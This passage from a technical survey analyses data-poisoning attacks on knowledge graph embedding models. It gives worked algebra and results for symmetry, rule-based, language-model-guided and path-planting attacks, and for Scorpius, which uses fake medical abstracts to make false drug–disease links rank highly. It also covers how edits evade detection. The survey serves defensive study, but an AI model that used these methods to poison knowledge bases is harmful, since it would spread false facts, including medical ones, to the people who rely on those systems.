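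For example, let s = (1, 1), r = (1, 0.5), o = (2, 0) and o′ = (0.5, 1). The target scores 2 and the decoy scores 1. The attacker adds (o′, r, s), whose score has the gradient s ∘ r = (1, 0.5) with respect to o′. A gradient step of size 1 moves o′ to (1.5, 1.5), which raises the decoy's score to 1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25, above the target's 2.

Training also moves s. The gradient with respect to s is r ∘ o′ = (0.5, 0.5), so a step of the same size takes s to (1.5, 1.5). If both vectors move, the decoy's score rises to about 3.4, but the target's also rises, to 3.

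The cosine method can avoid helping the target. If o′ is (−1, 0), which points opposite to o, the same two steps take s to (0, 1) and o′ to (0, 0.5). The target's score falls from 2 to 0, while the decoy's rises from −1 to 0.25. This may be why the cosine method did the most damage to DistMult on all three graphs in the paper.

### Why it also works on other models

Bhardwaj and colleagues also attribute the attack's success on ComplEx and ConvE to these models giving a triple and its reverse equal or similar scores. Only DistMult always does this. In ComplEx, the two scores are equal if the relation's vector is real but opposite if it is purely imaginary, in which case adding the reversed triple would lower the decoy's score.

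For ConvE, the likelier cause is again that it is trained in both directions with the same vector for each relation. To predict the subject of (o′, r, s), the model must predict o′ from s and r, just as it does when it answers (s, r, ?) with the decoy. The code handles the two directions separately, though, so the match may be only approximate.

The added triple (o′, r, s) harms TransE for a different reason, which is that it moves s. This triple fits best when s = o′ + r, but the decoy fits best when s + r = o′, so if the added triple fits perfectly, the decoy is off by twice the length of r. For example, let s = (0, 0), r = (1, 0), o = (1, 0) and o′ = (0, 2). The added triple pulls s towards o′ + r = (1, 2). If s stops halfway, at (0.5, 1), then s + r is (1.5, 1), and the target's distance has grown from 0 to 1.12. The decoy is still further away, at 1.80, but any other entity near (1.5,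 1) now outranks the target.

### Results on WN18RR and FB15k-237

The targets were the same top-ten test triples as in this paper's test of direct addition, with 1,195 to 1,369 per model on WN18RR and 3,342 to 5,359 on FB15k-237. The table gives their MRR after retraining. Cells with three values show the results for decoys chosen by soft truth, rank and cosine, in that order.

| | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
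|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WN18RR** | | | | |
| Clean | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Random additions in the neighbourhood | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| Direct addition | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Symmetry | 0.66 / 0.61 / 0.57 | 0.56 / 0.56 / 0.62 | 0.61 / 0.62 / 0.67 | 0.57 / 0.25 / 0.24 |
| Inversion | 0.87 / 0.86 / 0.83 | 0.86 / 0.85 / 0.80 | 0.90 / 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.34 / 0.25 / 0.25 |
| Composition | 0.86 / 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.86 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.89 / 0.89 / 0.88 | 0.53 / 0.57 / 0.53 |
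| **FB15k-237** | | | | |
| Clean | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Direct addition | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Symmetry | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.46 | 0.56 / 0.53 / 0.51 | 0.51 / 0.55 / 0.52 | 0.62 / 0.53 / 0.55 |
| Inversion | 0.55 / 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.54 / 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.56 / 0.55 / 0.56 | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.59 |
| Composition | 0.56 / 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.55 / 0.55 / 0.56 | 0.57 / 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.69 / 0.63 |

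On WN18RR, the best symmetry attack lowered MRR by 37% for DistMult and ComplEx, 34% for ConvE and 33% for TransE. (The paper reports 33% for ComplEx, which does not match its MRR values.) Earlier attacks that added triples had much smaller effects on the multiplicative models.

Most targets fell only a few places. ComplEx's Hits@1 dropped from 0.84 to 0.24, but its MRR was still 0.56, so the targets not ranked first had an average reciprocal rank of about 0.42. That corresponds to second or third place, as you would expect if a single decoy had overtaken each target. The best deletions in the previous section pushed many targets much further down.

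On FB15k-237, the best symmetry attack lowered MRR by 25% for DistMult and by about 16% for the others. Random additions in the neighbourhood would have caused part of this drop, as they left ComplEx at an MRR of 0.54, ConvE at 0.56 and TransE at 0.60. Bhardwaj and colleagues again cite the graph's density and suggest an attacker would need more additions per target. They also report that their attacks beat every earlier one on all models and both graphs, although to two decimals their best attack only ties with direct addition for TransE on WN18RR and ComplEx on FB15k-237.

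Two additions for each of ComplEx's 1,369 targets on WN18RR total up to 2,738 triples, or 3.2% of the training graph. For TransE on FB15k-237, the figure is 3.9%. As in the CRIAGE experiments, additions meant for one target can affect others, so the results do not measure the effect of making only two additions for a single target.

The symmetry attack is fast. On WN18, it took 20 to 35 seconds to choose the additions for all the targets, compared with 82 to 667 seconds for direct addition. Composition with soft truth took 8 to 101 minutes, not counting the clustering, and the extra time brought no improvement on most models. Bhardwaj (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Representation Learning for Knowledge Graphs*, concludes more generally that the simpler attacks match or outperform those that need more computation.

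### Inversion on WN18

The inversion attack had little to exploit on WN18RR and FB15k-237 because their creators had removed inverse relations. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments on WN18, which still has them. This table gives the lowest MRR among the three decoy methods.

| | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
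| Random additions in the neighbourhood | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Symmetry | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Inversion | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Composition | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.53 |

ComplEx was the only model that inversion damaged more than symmetry did. Inversion lowered its MRR by 15% and its Hits@1 from 0.99 to 0.68, while symmetry lowered its MRR by 10% and its Hits@1 to 0.79. On ConvE, symmetry lowered MRR by 27.5%, although the paper reports 17%.

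The algebra of ComplEx explains its result well. If the vector of rᵢ is the complex conjugate of r, then f(o′, rᵢ, s) always equals f(s, r, o′). For example, with s = 1, r = i and o′ = i, both scores are 1, while the reversed triple (o′, r, s) scores −1. "Hypernym" and "hyponym" are inverses like r and rᵢ, so adding a false hyponym triple raises the score of the matching hypernym decoy, while adding a reversed hypernym triple can lower it.

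Inversion did hardly more damage to DistMult than random additions, though the same reasoning predicts that it should do as much as symmetry. If DistMult gives a relation and its inverse the same vector, a triple with either one trains the decoy. Most likely, the search for the inverse relation picked the wrong one, which would fit the doubts about its formula. This is a guess, because the paper does not list the relations that the search selected.

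### The attacks that improved TransE

On WN18RR, the composition attack raised the MRR of TransE's targets from 0.36 to between 0.53 and 0.57, an increase of 47% to 58%. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the decoys' ranks had improved too. They suggest that TransE is so sensitive to composition that adding the pattern to a graph without composed relations helps it predict all triples, including the targets.

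TransE's geometry can explain why the targets did not get worse, but not why they improved. The two added triples pull o′ towards s + r₁ + r₂, which is close to s + r. This raises the decoy's score, but o is already near that point, so its score need not fall much.

Composition cannot be the whole explanation either, because the symmetry attack also raised TransE's MRR when decoys were chosen by soft truth, from 0.36 to 0.57 on WN18RR and from 0.65 to 0.74 on WN18. Soft truth favours an o′ for which (o′, r, s) is already plausible, and adding such a triple barely changes TransE's embedding of s.

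A possible common cause is a weakness in the clean model, which had a Hits@1 of only 0.03 on these WN18RR targets. To fit a symmetric relation, TransE needs both s + r ≈ o and o + r ≈ s, which forces r towards zero. The entity nearest to s + r is then s itself, which outranks the correct answer. Additions that happened to move r away from zero would fix this problem. Hits@1 rose to between 0.27 and 0.36 after the attacks that improved MRR, which is consistent with this explanation, but the experiments did not test it.

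### What the attacks reveal about the models

Bhardwaj and colleagues propose that the attacks can also help diagnose models. If a model relies on a pattern, an attack through that pattern should work, so they take the success of the symmetry attacks as a sign that all four models are sensitive to symmetry. But an attack can also work for other reasons. According to the survey *Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2022), TransE can capture inversion and composition but not symmetry. On WN18, however, the symmetry attack hurt TransE most, while the inversion and composition attacks did less damage than random additions in the neighbourhood.

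A model that can represent a pattern does not necessarily predict it well either. In *A Comprehensive Study on Knowledge Graph Embedding over Relational Patterns* (2023), TransE, which cannot represent symmetry, predicted the symmetric relations of FB15k-237 better than five of the six models that can.

A failed attack is just as ambiguous, since the model may never have had a chance to learn the pattern. Bhardwaj and colleagues say that no study formally measures which patterns the benchmarks contain, which makes claims about what models have learned hard to verify. Two sets of counts exist, but they differ greatly. *Bringing Light Into the Dark* (2020) accepts a pattern only if the head holds in at least 97% of the cases where the body does. *Pattern Over-Generalization of Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Kim and Kim, 2026) includes patterns that occur only once.

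| | Symmetry | Inversion | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Holds in at least 97% of cases** | | | |
| WN18RR | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| FB15k-237 | 3 | 0 | 147 |
| **Occurs at least once** | | | |
| WN18RR | 5 | 10 | 35 |
| FB15k-237 | 44 | 280 | 5,873 |

The composition figures are not fully comparable because the stricter count covers composed relations, while the looser one covers combinations of relations. An intermediate threshold would produce different counts. *CoDEx* (2020), a benchmark published with its own pattern analysis, treats a relation as symmetric if at least 50% of its pairs also occur in reverse.

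The stricter counts support the explanation that the inversion attack failed on WN18RR because the dataset lacks inverse relations, but they do not support a similar explanation for the composition attack on FB15k-237, which did hardly any damage even though the dataset has 147 composed relations. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that this is because models are biased towards shorter patterns. The flaw in how the attack chooses the bridging entity may also be a cause, at least for the multiplicative models.

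The choice of targets may also favour symmetry. *Bringing Light Into the Dark* reports that nearly all models predict symmetric relations well on WN18RR. Because targets had to rank in the top ten before the attack, triples with these relations are probably overrepresented among them. An attack on a random sample of true triples could produce a different ranking of the patterns.

The looser counts matter if a model can learn a pattern from very few examples, and Kim and Kim argue that it can. Suppose TransE perfectly fits one chain (x, r₁, y), (y, r₂, z) and its conclusion (x, r₃, z). Then r₁ + r₂ = r₃. This equation contains no entities, so the model will draw the same conclusion from every other chain of r₁ and r₂. Real training only approximates this, but Kim and Kim found something similar in PairRE, a model that scales the subject and object vectors separately. In FB15k-237, one film-related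 pattern held for only 22 of the 1,895 chains that matched its body, yet PairRE's relation vectors nearly satisfied the equation for it, as they did for a pattern with 5,033 instances.

Kim and Kim studied ordinary prediction errors, not poisoning, but if their account is right, an attacker would not need to find a rule the model already follows. A few planted examples could teach the model a false rule, which would affect many triples the attacker never touched. Bhardwaj and colleagues could not separate this effect from the intended one in their experiments, because they added thousands of triples at once and measured only the targets and their decoys. An attacker without access to the vectors could also find such rules, since symbolic systems can learn them from the graph alone.

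## Attacks without access to the model's parameters

All the attacks described so far use the victim model's learned vectors, which few owners would share. Four other attacks use something easier to obtain: the scores the model returns, rules learned from the graph, paths planted in the graph, or the names and descriptions of its entities.

### Learning from changes in a score

Banerjee and colleagues designed RATA (Risk Aware Targeted Attacker), which degrades a true link by adding triples. The attacker must be able to query the score of any triple. It looks for the additions that lower the target's score most without exceeding a budget for exposure risk, where each triple's risk is 1 minus its plausibility, as before.

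RATA searches by reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries sequences of actions and learns from rewards. Each episode starts from the clean graph, and the agent adds one triple at a time until it has spent the risk budget or made 50 additions. The attacker then obtains the target's score from a model trained on the changed graph and gives the agent the reward

(1 − 1/T + ε) × (fall in the target's score)

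where T is the length of the episode and ε is a constant below 1. With ε = 0.1, a fall of 0.3 earns 0.18 after two steps and 0.30 after ten. This makes the agent prefer many low-risk additions to a few risky ones. The reward comes only at the end because an addition that does little by itself may do more in combination with later ones.

To keep the search manageable, the agent chooses each triple in three stages, using a separate neural network for each of the subject, relation and object. On FB15k, it therefore compares 14,951 + 1,345 + 14,951 = 31,247 options for each triple it adds, instead of about 300 billion possible triples.

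This attack needs a new score after every episode, so it is less practical than the term "black-box" suggests. The default is 100 episodes per target, and no owner of a public model would retrain it on 100 trial graphs for an attacker. The attacker would have to train a substitute model instead. At the first section's estimate of 75 minutes per retraining, one target would take more than five days. The models that Banerjee and colleagues attacked are simpler and train faster, but the attack would still be slow.

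Their main experiment used 100 targets drawn at random from the 500 test triples with the highest scores. They ran direct addition and CRIAGE without a risk limit, added up the risk of the chosen triples, and set RATA's risk limit to a percentage of that total. The table gives the targets' MRR.

| | Clean | Direct addition | CRIAGE | RATA, 70% of risk | RATA, 80% | RATA, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
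| **FB15k** | | | | | | |
| TransE | 0.33 | 0.27 | – | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| TransR | 0.31 | 0.24 | – | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| DistMult | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| **WN18** | | | | | | |
| TransE | 0.41 | 0.29 | – | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| TransR | 0.44 | 0.30 | – | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| DistMult | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

With 80% of the risk, RATA roughly matched direct addition. It did worse than CRIAGE even with the full budget, so the paper's claim of state-of-the-art performance at a fraction of the risk holds only against direct addition, the weaker of the two white-box attacks. The experiment also has no random baseline. In the 2019 experiments on WN18, six random additions per target lowered TransE's MRR from 0.39 to 0.30, and RATA is allowed up to 50.

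CRIAGE's formula may explain why a risk limit weakens attacks so much. An added triple shifts the object's vector by an amount proportional to 1 − φ, which is also the triple's risk, so limiting total risk also limits the total shift, at least for vectors of similar length. RATA can then gain only by shifting the vector in a more useful direction. As the limit tightened, RATA lost strength more slowly than the older attacks, whose riskiest triples Banerjee and colleagues discarded to meet the same limit.

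RATA was less effective on 100 targets drawn from the 500 lowest-scoring test triples. Banerjee and colleagues explain that facts related to an implausible target tend to be implausible too, which makes them risky to add.

### Finding the evidence with rules

Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, in *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2022), proposed an attack that needs only the training graph. It degrades true links with one deletion or addition per target. Their method uses AnyBURL, a program that searches a graph for rules of these kinds:

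- (x, r₁, y) ⇒ (x, r, y), or the same with x and y swapped on one side
- (x, r₁, z) and (z, r₂, y) ⇒ (x, r, y)
- (x, r₁, a) ⇒ (x, r, b), where a and b are particular entities

A rule's confidence is the share of its predictions that appear in the graph. In the eight-triple graph of the first section, the rule that people live where their employer is based predicts homes for Ana, Ben and Carla. The graph contains the predictions for Ana and Carla, so the confidence is 2/3. Ben's missing home counts against the rule, even if the prediction is right. The rule that everyone who works for Acme lives in Lisbon has a confidence of only 1/2, because the graph contains its prediction for Ana but not for Ben.

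The attacker then reasons by abduction, which means starting from a conclusion and looking for facts that would explain it. The attacker collects all the rules that predict the target and picks the one with the highest confidence. For (Ben, lives in, Lisbon), that is the employer rule, which relies on (Ben, works for, Acme) and (Acme, based in, Lisbon). The attacker deletes one of these two triples at random.

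To add a triple, the attacker takes the triple that the deletion attack would remove and replaces one of its entities with a random entity that has never appeared in that position with that relation. In the example, this could produce (Ben, works for, Oslo). Learning the rules takes 100 seconds per graph, and choosing both edits for a target takes about 0.05 seconds.

### A flaw in the standard test

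Betz and colleagues found that the evaluation in the 2021 instance-attribution experiments exaggerated the damage from attacks because it shortened the list of known facts that filtered ranking removes. After an attack, the 2021 code left the deleted triples and all non-target test triples off this list.

Suppose Ana has homes in both Lisbon and Oslo, both facts are in the test set, and only the Lisbon one is a target. The filter removes Oslo from the ranking before the attack but not after it. If the model scores Oslo higher, Lisbon therefore drops to second place even though the model hasn't changed. An attacker could exploit this flaw by deleting a correct answer that scores higher than the target, since the evaluation would then count that answer as wrong.

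To measure the effect, Betz and colleagues selected deletions for ComplEx on FB15k-237 and changed the filter without retraining the model. The MRR fell from 1 to 0.756. When they carried out the attack and retrained the model, it fell to 0.619, so almost two thirds of the apparent damage came from the filter. The filter change is the main reason random edits looked so harmful on FB15k-237 in the earlier tables. Chance differences between training runs, which the first section suggested as the cause, account for a smaller part.

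The corrected test keeps the original filter and, for addition attacks, also includes the added triples in it. Betz and colleagues averaged five runs because the results varied substantially between runs. They also included a baseline that retrains the model on the unchanged graph. In the table, each pair gives the MRR after deletions and after additions. The white-box row takes the strongest of seven attacks for each result, which slightly favours white-box access.

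| | ComplEx | DistMult | ConvE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **WN18RR** | | | |
| Retraining only | 0.981 / 0.983 | 0.992 / 0.993 | 0.998 / 0.999 |
| Random edit in the neighbourhood | 0.890 / 0.982 | 0.916 / 0.995 | 0.901 / 0.999 |
| Strongest white-box attack | 0.272 / 0.887 | 0.237 / 0.890 | 0.174 / 0.927 |
| Rules | 0.278 / 0.874 | 0.244 / 0.876 | 0.175 / 0.878 |
| **FB15k-237** | | | |
| Retraining only | 0.853 / 0.865 | 0.865 / 0.870 | 0.821 / 0.820 |
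| Random edit in the neighbourhood | 0.873 / 0.863 | 0.869 / 0.870 | 0.818 / 0.788 |
| Strongest white-box attack | 0.814 / 0.845 | 0.817 / 0.828 | 0.777 / 0.779 |
| Rules | 0.817 / 0.856 | 0.822 / 0.843 | 0.775 / 0.799 |

On WN18RR, the rule-based deletions did almost exactly as much damage as the best white-box deletions, and the rule-based additions did more damage than any white-box attack. On FB15k-237, no attack lowered the MRR to more than 0.05 below its value after retraining alone. Random deletions left ComplEx with a higher MRR than retraining alone, so differences of 0.02 between attacks on this graph may be noise.

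The rules also help explain the gap between the graphs. A typical WN18RR target is (breakable, related form, break), which AnyBURL derives from the reversed triple with a confidence of 0.92. Betz and colleagues report that this rule explains many of the targets, partly because the test includes only triples that the model ranks first in both directions. This supports the earlier suggestion that the successful attribution attacks mostly deleted reversed triples.

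One example from FB15k-237 is the prediction that the voice actor Miyuki Sawashiro is Japanese. The best rule uses her birth in Tokyo, but the graph also records that she lives there and that she is a Japanese voice actor. Deleting one explanation after another revealed these alternative explanations, and many targets had several strong ones. This supports the earlier account based on the graph's density.

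Betz and colleagues left Gradient Rollback out of the comparison because its developers had pointed to possible mistakes in the 2021 implementation. Its poor results as an attack may therefore be weak evidence of how well the method works.

### Planting a path to a false fact

The attacks by Banerjee, Betz and their colleagues demote true links. *MaSS* (You, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), short for "model-agnostic, semantic and stealthy", instead promotes false ones. It adds triples that form an "indicative path" from the subject of the false fact to its object. For (Ben, lives in, Oslo), adding (Ben, works for, Borealis) would complete such a path, as in the composition attack.

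You and colleagues derive a theory in which the attack's success against an unknown model depends on how plausible the triples on the path are. TransE gives a simple illustration. Let the path run from s through z to the false object o′, by the relations r₁ and r₂. Then

s + r − o′ = (s + r₁ − z) + (z + r₂ − o′) + (r − r₁ − r₂)

The length of the left side is the distance that determines the false triple's score, and it cannot exceed the sum of the lengths of the three terms on the right. The first two terms are the errors of the triples on the path, and the third is the error in composing the relations. The false triple is therefore plausible if the path's triples are plausible and the relations compose closely. For example, if the path's triples have errors of 0.3 and 0.2 and the relations compose exactly, the false triple's error is at most 0.5.

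*MaSS* searches for paths that serve the attack, satisfy semantic constraints and leave the model's other predictions intact. For example, a constraint on types would allow (Ben, works for, Borealis) but not (Ben, works for, Oslo). This may be a better way to choose a path than the formula used by the composition attack in the previous section, which favoured bridging entities with implausible triples.

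You et al. report that the *MaSS* attack was effective against six typical embedding models without using their parameters. Their tests on FB15k-237 also included DeepPath, a reinforcement-learning method for reasoning over knowledge graphs. They measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model predicts the false fact. This rate can't be compared with a fall in the MRR of true links, so we can't tell from it whether *MaSS* is stronger or weaker than the white-box attacks tested on the same graph.

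### Letting a language model choose

LLMAtKGE, which Li and colleagues published in October 2025, also makes one edit per target to degrade a true link. The attacker needs the graph and the names and descriptions of its entities. A language model uses this text to choose the edit.

For a deletion, the attack first uses Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to turn each triple in the target's neighbourhood into a vector. It keeps the triples most similar to the target, at most 10 on WN18RR and 30 on FB15k-237. It then presents these candidates as a multiple-choice question to Qwen3, a language model of the same size. The prompt can also contain a worked example and descriptions of the entities. Qwen3 outputs the number of a triple and an explanation of the choice.

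The shortlist is necessary because long lists can exceed the model's input limit and make its answers indecisive. In one case, the output switched between two candidates and included the words "really confused". Li and colleagues also improved the filter by training Llama 3 to distinguish true triples from false ones, using extra information about each entity's more distant neighbours.

To make a triple to add, the attack replaces one entity in the influential triple. It picks the replacement from a shortlist of well-connected entities within three steps of the target but not directly linked to it.

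The table compares LLMAtKGE with the rule-based attack and with PLM-Attack, a 2024 method that combines a smaller language model with random walks through the graph. It again gives MRR after deletions and after additions. The white-box row shows the better of the two white-box attacks that Li and colleagues ran.

| | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WN18RR** | | | | |
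| Random | 0.88 / 0.97 | 0.87 / 0.97 | 0.86 / 0.99 | 0.73 / 0.82 |
| White-box | 0.30 / 0.88 | 0.29 / 0.88 | 0.71 / 0.97 | 0.59 / 0.83 |
| Rules | 0.29 / 0.86 | 0.31 / 0.82 | 0.22 / 0.88 | 0.54 / 0.81 |
| PLM-Attack | 0.29 / 0.94 | 0.31 / 0.93 | 0.20 / 0.90 | 0.67 / 0.84 |
| LLMAtKGE | 0.21 / 0.92 | 0.21 / 0.91 | 0.14 / 0.87 | 0.66 / 0.81 |
| **FB15k-237** | | | | |
| Random | 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.62 / 0.66 | 0.76 / 0.74 |
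| White-box | 0.62 / 0.64 | 0.60 / 0.69 | 0.53 / 0.63 | 0.63 / 0.73 |
| Rules | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.59 / 0.65 | 0.66 / 0.74 |
| PLM-Attack | 0.57 / 0.65 | 0.60 / 0.66 | 0.56 / 0.63 | 0.66 / 0.74 |
| LLMAtKGE | 0.65 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.68 | 0.53 / 0.61 | 0.64 / 0.65 |

On WN18RR, LLMAtKGE made the most damaging deletions for the three multiplicative models, but its additions were weaker than the rule-based ones for DistMult and ComplEx. On FB15k-237, its clearest success was adding triples against TransE, which lowered the MRR to 0.65, compared with 0.74 for random additions.

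The experiment may overstate LLMAtKGE's strength. Li and colleagues tested different prompts on WN18RR, and their main comparison reports deletion results from the prompt without entity descriptions for the multiplicative models but from the prompt with them for TransE. Without descriptions, TransE's MRR would have been 0.73, and the attack would have done no better than random deletion. An attacker who cannot observe the victim's results would not know which prompt to use. The comparison also omits the strongest white-box attacks on ConvE. In the 2021 experiments, an attack using a gradient score lowered ConvE's MRR on WN18RR to 0.17, close to LLMAtKGE's 0.14.

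Li and colleagues' random baselines on FB15k-237 are close to the 2021 figures and far below those Betz and colleagues obtained with the corrected filter, so Li and colleagues probably used the old filter. If so, much of the apparent damage on that graph is not due to any attack.

On WN18RR, the language model may simply be choosing reversed triples to delete, as it did in the earlier example of "feverish" and "pyrexia". The worked example in the prompt also recommends a reversed triple, although the answer printed at its end has the wrong number. The model does not depend on this hint, since removing the example made the attack on DistMult only slightly weaker (0.24 instead of 0.21). A program of a few lines could also look up reversed triples, but Li and colleagues did not include one as a baseline.

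The paper presents the written reasons as an advantage over attacks that only output a triple. The reasons are easy to read but not always correct. In the pyrexia example, the language model correctly took (hyperpyrexia, hypernym, pyrexia) to mean that hyperpyrexia is a kind of pyrexia, but then read (pyrexia, hypernym, symptom) in reverse and dismissed it as an error. The reasons describe how the language model made its choice, not how the embedding model reached its prediction. Only the retraining experiment tests whether the chosen triple affected that prediction.

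### Why the same edit harms different models

Betz and colleagues explain the success of their attack by assuming that an embedding model encodes the statistical regularities of its graph and that rules can express those regularities. *From Latent to Lucid* uses a similar idea to explain individual predictions. It notes that entities with similar neighbourhoods get similar vectors, and looks for the shared triples behind the similarity. If different models learn the same regularities from the same graph, an attacker who finds those regularities can harm all of the models without seeing their parameters.

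An attack that doesn't use the model's parameters can do more damage than one that does. On WN18RR, under the corrected test, deletions chosen by a rule about symmetric relations lowered ConvE's MRR to 0.175, while deletions chosen by the cosine similarity of ConvE's own feature vectors left it at 0.981. Access to the parameters was of little use in the second attack because it relied on the wrong measure of similarity.

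Deletions can transfer between models that are not very similar, because WN18RR is so sparse that removing the mirror of a target may remove nearly all the evidence for it, whatever model the owner trains. Additions are a stricter test of transfer because the new triple has to affect the models in similar ways. In the corrected test, the rule-based additions lowered the MRR of all three models to about 0.88, so they transferred, but the effect was modest.

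The experiments by Li and colleagues show a limit to transfer. Every target had to rank first under all four models, and the choice of edit did not use the victim's parameters, so apart from the change of prompt the models faced the same deletions. The MRR fell to 0.21 or below for the multiplicative models but only to 0.66 for TransE. (There may have been few targets, since TransE ranked so few WN18RR triples first in 2021.)

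Li and colleagues suggest that language models transfer poorly to additive models because their attention mechanism uses dot products. This is unlikely to be the direct cause, since the retrained model is affected by which triple is missing, not by how the attacker found it. More probably, TransE relies on different triples than DistMult and ComplEx do. Rule-based deletions hurt TransE more than the language model's deletions do, leaving it with an MRR of 0.54, but they hurt DistMult and ComplEx less.

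### How stealthy the edits are

Banerjee, Betz, Li and their colleagues did not run a detector on the poisoned graphs. Banerjee and colleagues use their risk measure as a stand-in for one, reasoning that a moderator could score new triples with the existing model. But RATA optimises against that same score, and a different model or a person who knows the subject might reject triples that the original model accepts. The measure also limits the total risk but not the number of edits. With up to 50 additions for each of 100 targets, RATA could add 5,000 triples to WN18, equal to 3.5% of its training graph.

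Betz and colleagues add triples that are senseless by design. A program that lists which entities have appeared in each position of each relation would flag all of them, but it would also flag some legitimate additions, such as the first employee of a new company. The language model's additions are subtler. In the pyrexia example, it replaced "pyrexia" with "unfitness", which produced a triple stating that "unfitness" and "feverish" are derived from each other. Both words suit the relation, so the triple would probably pass a type check, but anyone who read it would see that it is wrong.

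Deletions leave no false statement to find. The target is a test triple, so it is not in the training graph, and deleting its mirror removes the only recorded direction of the link. A defender who has only the current graph therefore finds no unpaired triple that would point to the deletion, but the edit history would still show it.

You et al. define stealth differently. They want the attacked model to give wrong answers only to certain queries, so that an owner who monitors overall accuracy would notice nothing. However, any targeted attack can easily meet this standard. FB15k-237 has 20,438 test triples, so even if 100 of them fell from first place to the bottom of their rankings, the overall MRR would drop by only about 0.005. Normal accuracy also doesn't show that the planted triples would go unnoticed in an inspection.

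The semantic constraints in *MaSS* address that problem more directly, and its theory suggests that promoting a link may be easier to hide than degrading one. An attacker who promotes a link through a path wants the triples on it to be plausible, which also makes them less likely to attract attention. Degrading a link through the kind of pull used in CRIAGE works best with implausible triples, which are the riskiest to add.

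## Making a false drug–disease link rank highly

Most poisoning experiments try to lower the rank of a true link, but someone with a product to sell would want a false link to rank near the top. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, tested this kind of promotion on a graph of drugs, diseases and genes. In their attack, Scorpius, the attacker writes the abstract of a fake medical paper, and the software that builds the graph turns it into a triple, whereas in the other attacks the attacker edits the graph directly.

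### From an abstract to a triple

Yang and colleagues built their graph from 3,818,528 abstracts in Medline, a database of medical literature. One program marks the names of drugs, diseases and genes in each sentence. A second parses the grammar and finds the shortest chain of words that connects two of the names. A lookup table then converts this chain into a relation, such as "treatment" or "inhibitor". If different papers give different relations for the same pair, the graph uses the most common one. The graph has 59,927 entities, including 16,468 drugs and 5,379 diseases.

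If no real paper has linked a pair, a single sentence decides the relation, so the vote does not protect that pair. The graph also stores each triple only once, so a link found in one abstract counts as much in training as a link found in a thousand.

The software does not extract every false link that an abstract contains. Yang and colleagues tested four extraction programs on real abstracts after replacing the drug and disease in each with an unlinked pair. Each program extracted a link for at least 30% of the 2,000 pairs, and for at least 20% even when 60% of the words had also been changed. Scorpius makes extraction more likely by starting from a sentence whose wording the software already extracts as the desired relation. ChatGPT expands the sentence into an abstract, and BioBART, a language model for biomedical text, rewrites part of it.

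### Choosing which link to plant

The planted link can join the drug to something other than the disease. In the paper's example, the attacker wants pregabalin, a drug for nerve pain, to rank highly for pterygia (growths on the surface of the eye), and plants a link that records pregabalin as an inhibitor of the protein elastin. This resembles the indicative paths of *MaSS*, except that Scorpius adds only one link and relies on the existing graph for the rest of the path.

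The algebra of DistMult shows how such a detour can work. Training on (drug, inhibitor, gene) pulls the drug's vector in the direction of inhibitor ∘ gene. A step of size α then changes the score of (drug, treatment, disease) by

α (inhibitor ∘ gene) · (treatment ∘ disease)

which is positive if the two products point in similar directions. Suppose the drug is (0.5, 0), treatment ∘ disease is (1, 2) and inhibitor ∘ gene is (2, 1). The target starts with a score of 0.5. With α = 0.5, the drug moves to (1.5, 0.5) and the target's score rises to 2.5. The direct link would have moved the drug to (1, 1) and raised the score to 3. It does more for the attacker in this example, but anyone who looks up the drug and the disease would find it at once.

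For each target, Scorpius collects 20 entities near the drug and 20 near the disease, and lists every possible link among them. It discards links already in the graph and links whose combination of entity types and relation never occurs there. It gives each remaining link two scores. The poisonous score uses an influence function to estimate how much adding the link would help the target. The concealing score is the clean model's score for the link, on the assumption that a plausible link attracts less attention.

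Scorpius converts each set of scores into probabilities with a softmax, which divides exp(score) by the sum of that quantity over all candidates, and multiplies the two probabilities. Since the sums are the same for every candidate, the winner is simply the link with the highest value of

poisonous score + concealing score

The poisonous and concealing scores have no common unit. Suppose the direct link has a poisonous score of 0.9 and a concealing score of 3, while the link through the gene has scores of 0.4 and 5. The gene link has the higher total, 5.4 to 3.9, but only because concealing scores vary over a wider range. The formula doesn't correct for this, so the balance between effect and concealment may differ between embedding models.

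Selecting links this way also requires a well-informed attacker. Computing the influence function takes the vectors of a trained model, although an attacker could train a substitute on the same public abstracts. The attacker must also know the defender's filter, because the final version of the formula excludes any link the filter would reject.

An earlier promotion attack, described in *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2021), works in the opposite order. It targets models that answer more complex queries, and the attacker wants every query with a certain pattern to return a chosen answer. The attacker first computes the vectors that would produce this answer, then searches for a limited number of facts to add that would move the real vectors towards them. This is closer to CRIAGE, which also optimises a vector before looking for a matching triple.

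### How far the ranks moved

Yang and colleagues tested DistMult, ConvE and ComplEx. They first added a direct link between each drug and its target disease, without writing any text. Before this edit, 0.3% of the drugs ranked first for their target disease and 1.9% ranked in the top ten. Afterwards, 48.2% ranked first and 64.3% ranked in the top ten. Rankings changed less in ConvE than in the other two models, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the parameters ConvE shares across the whole graph.

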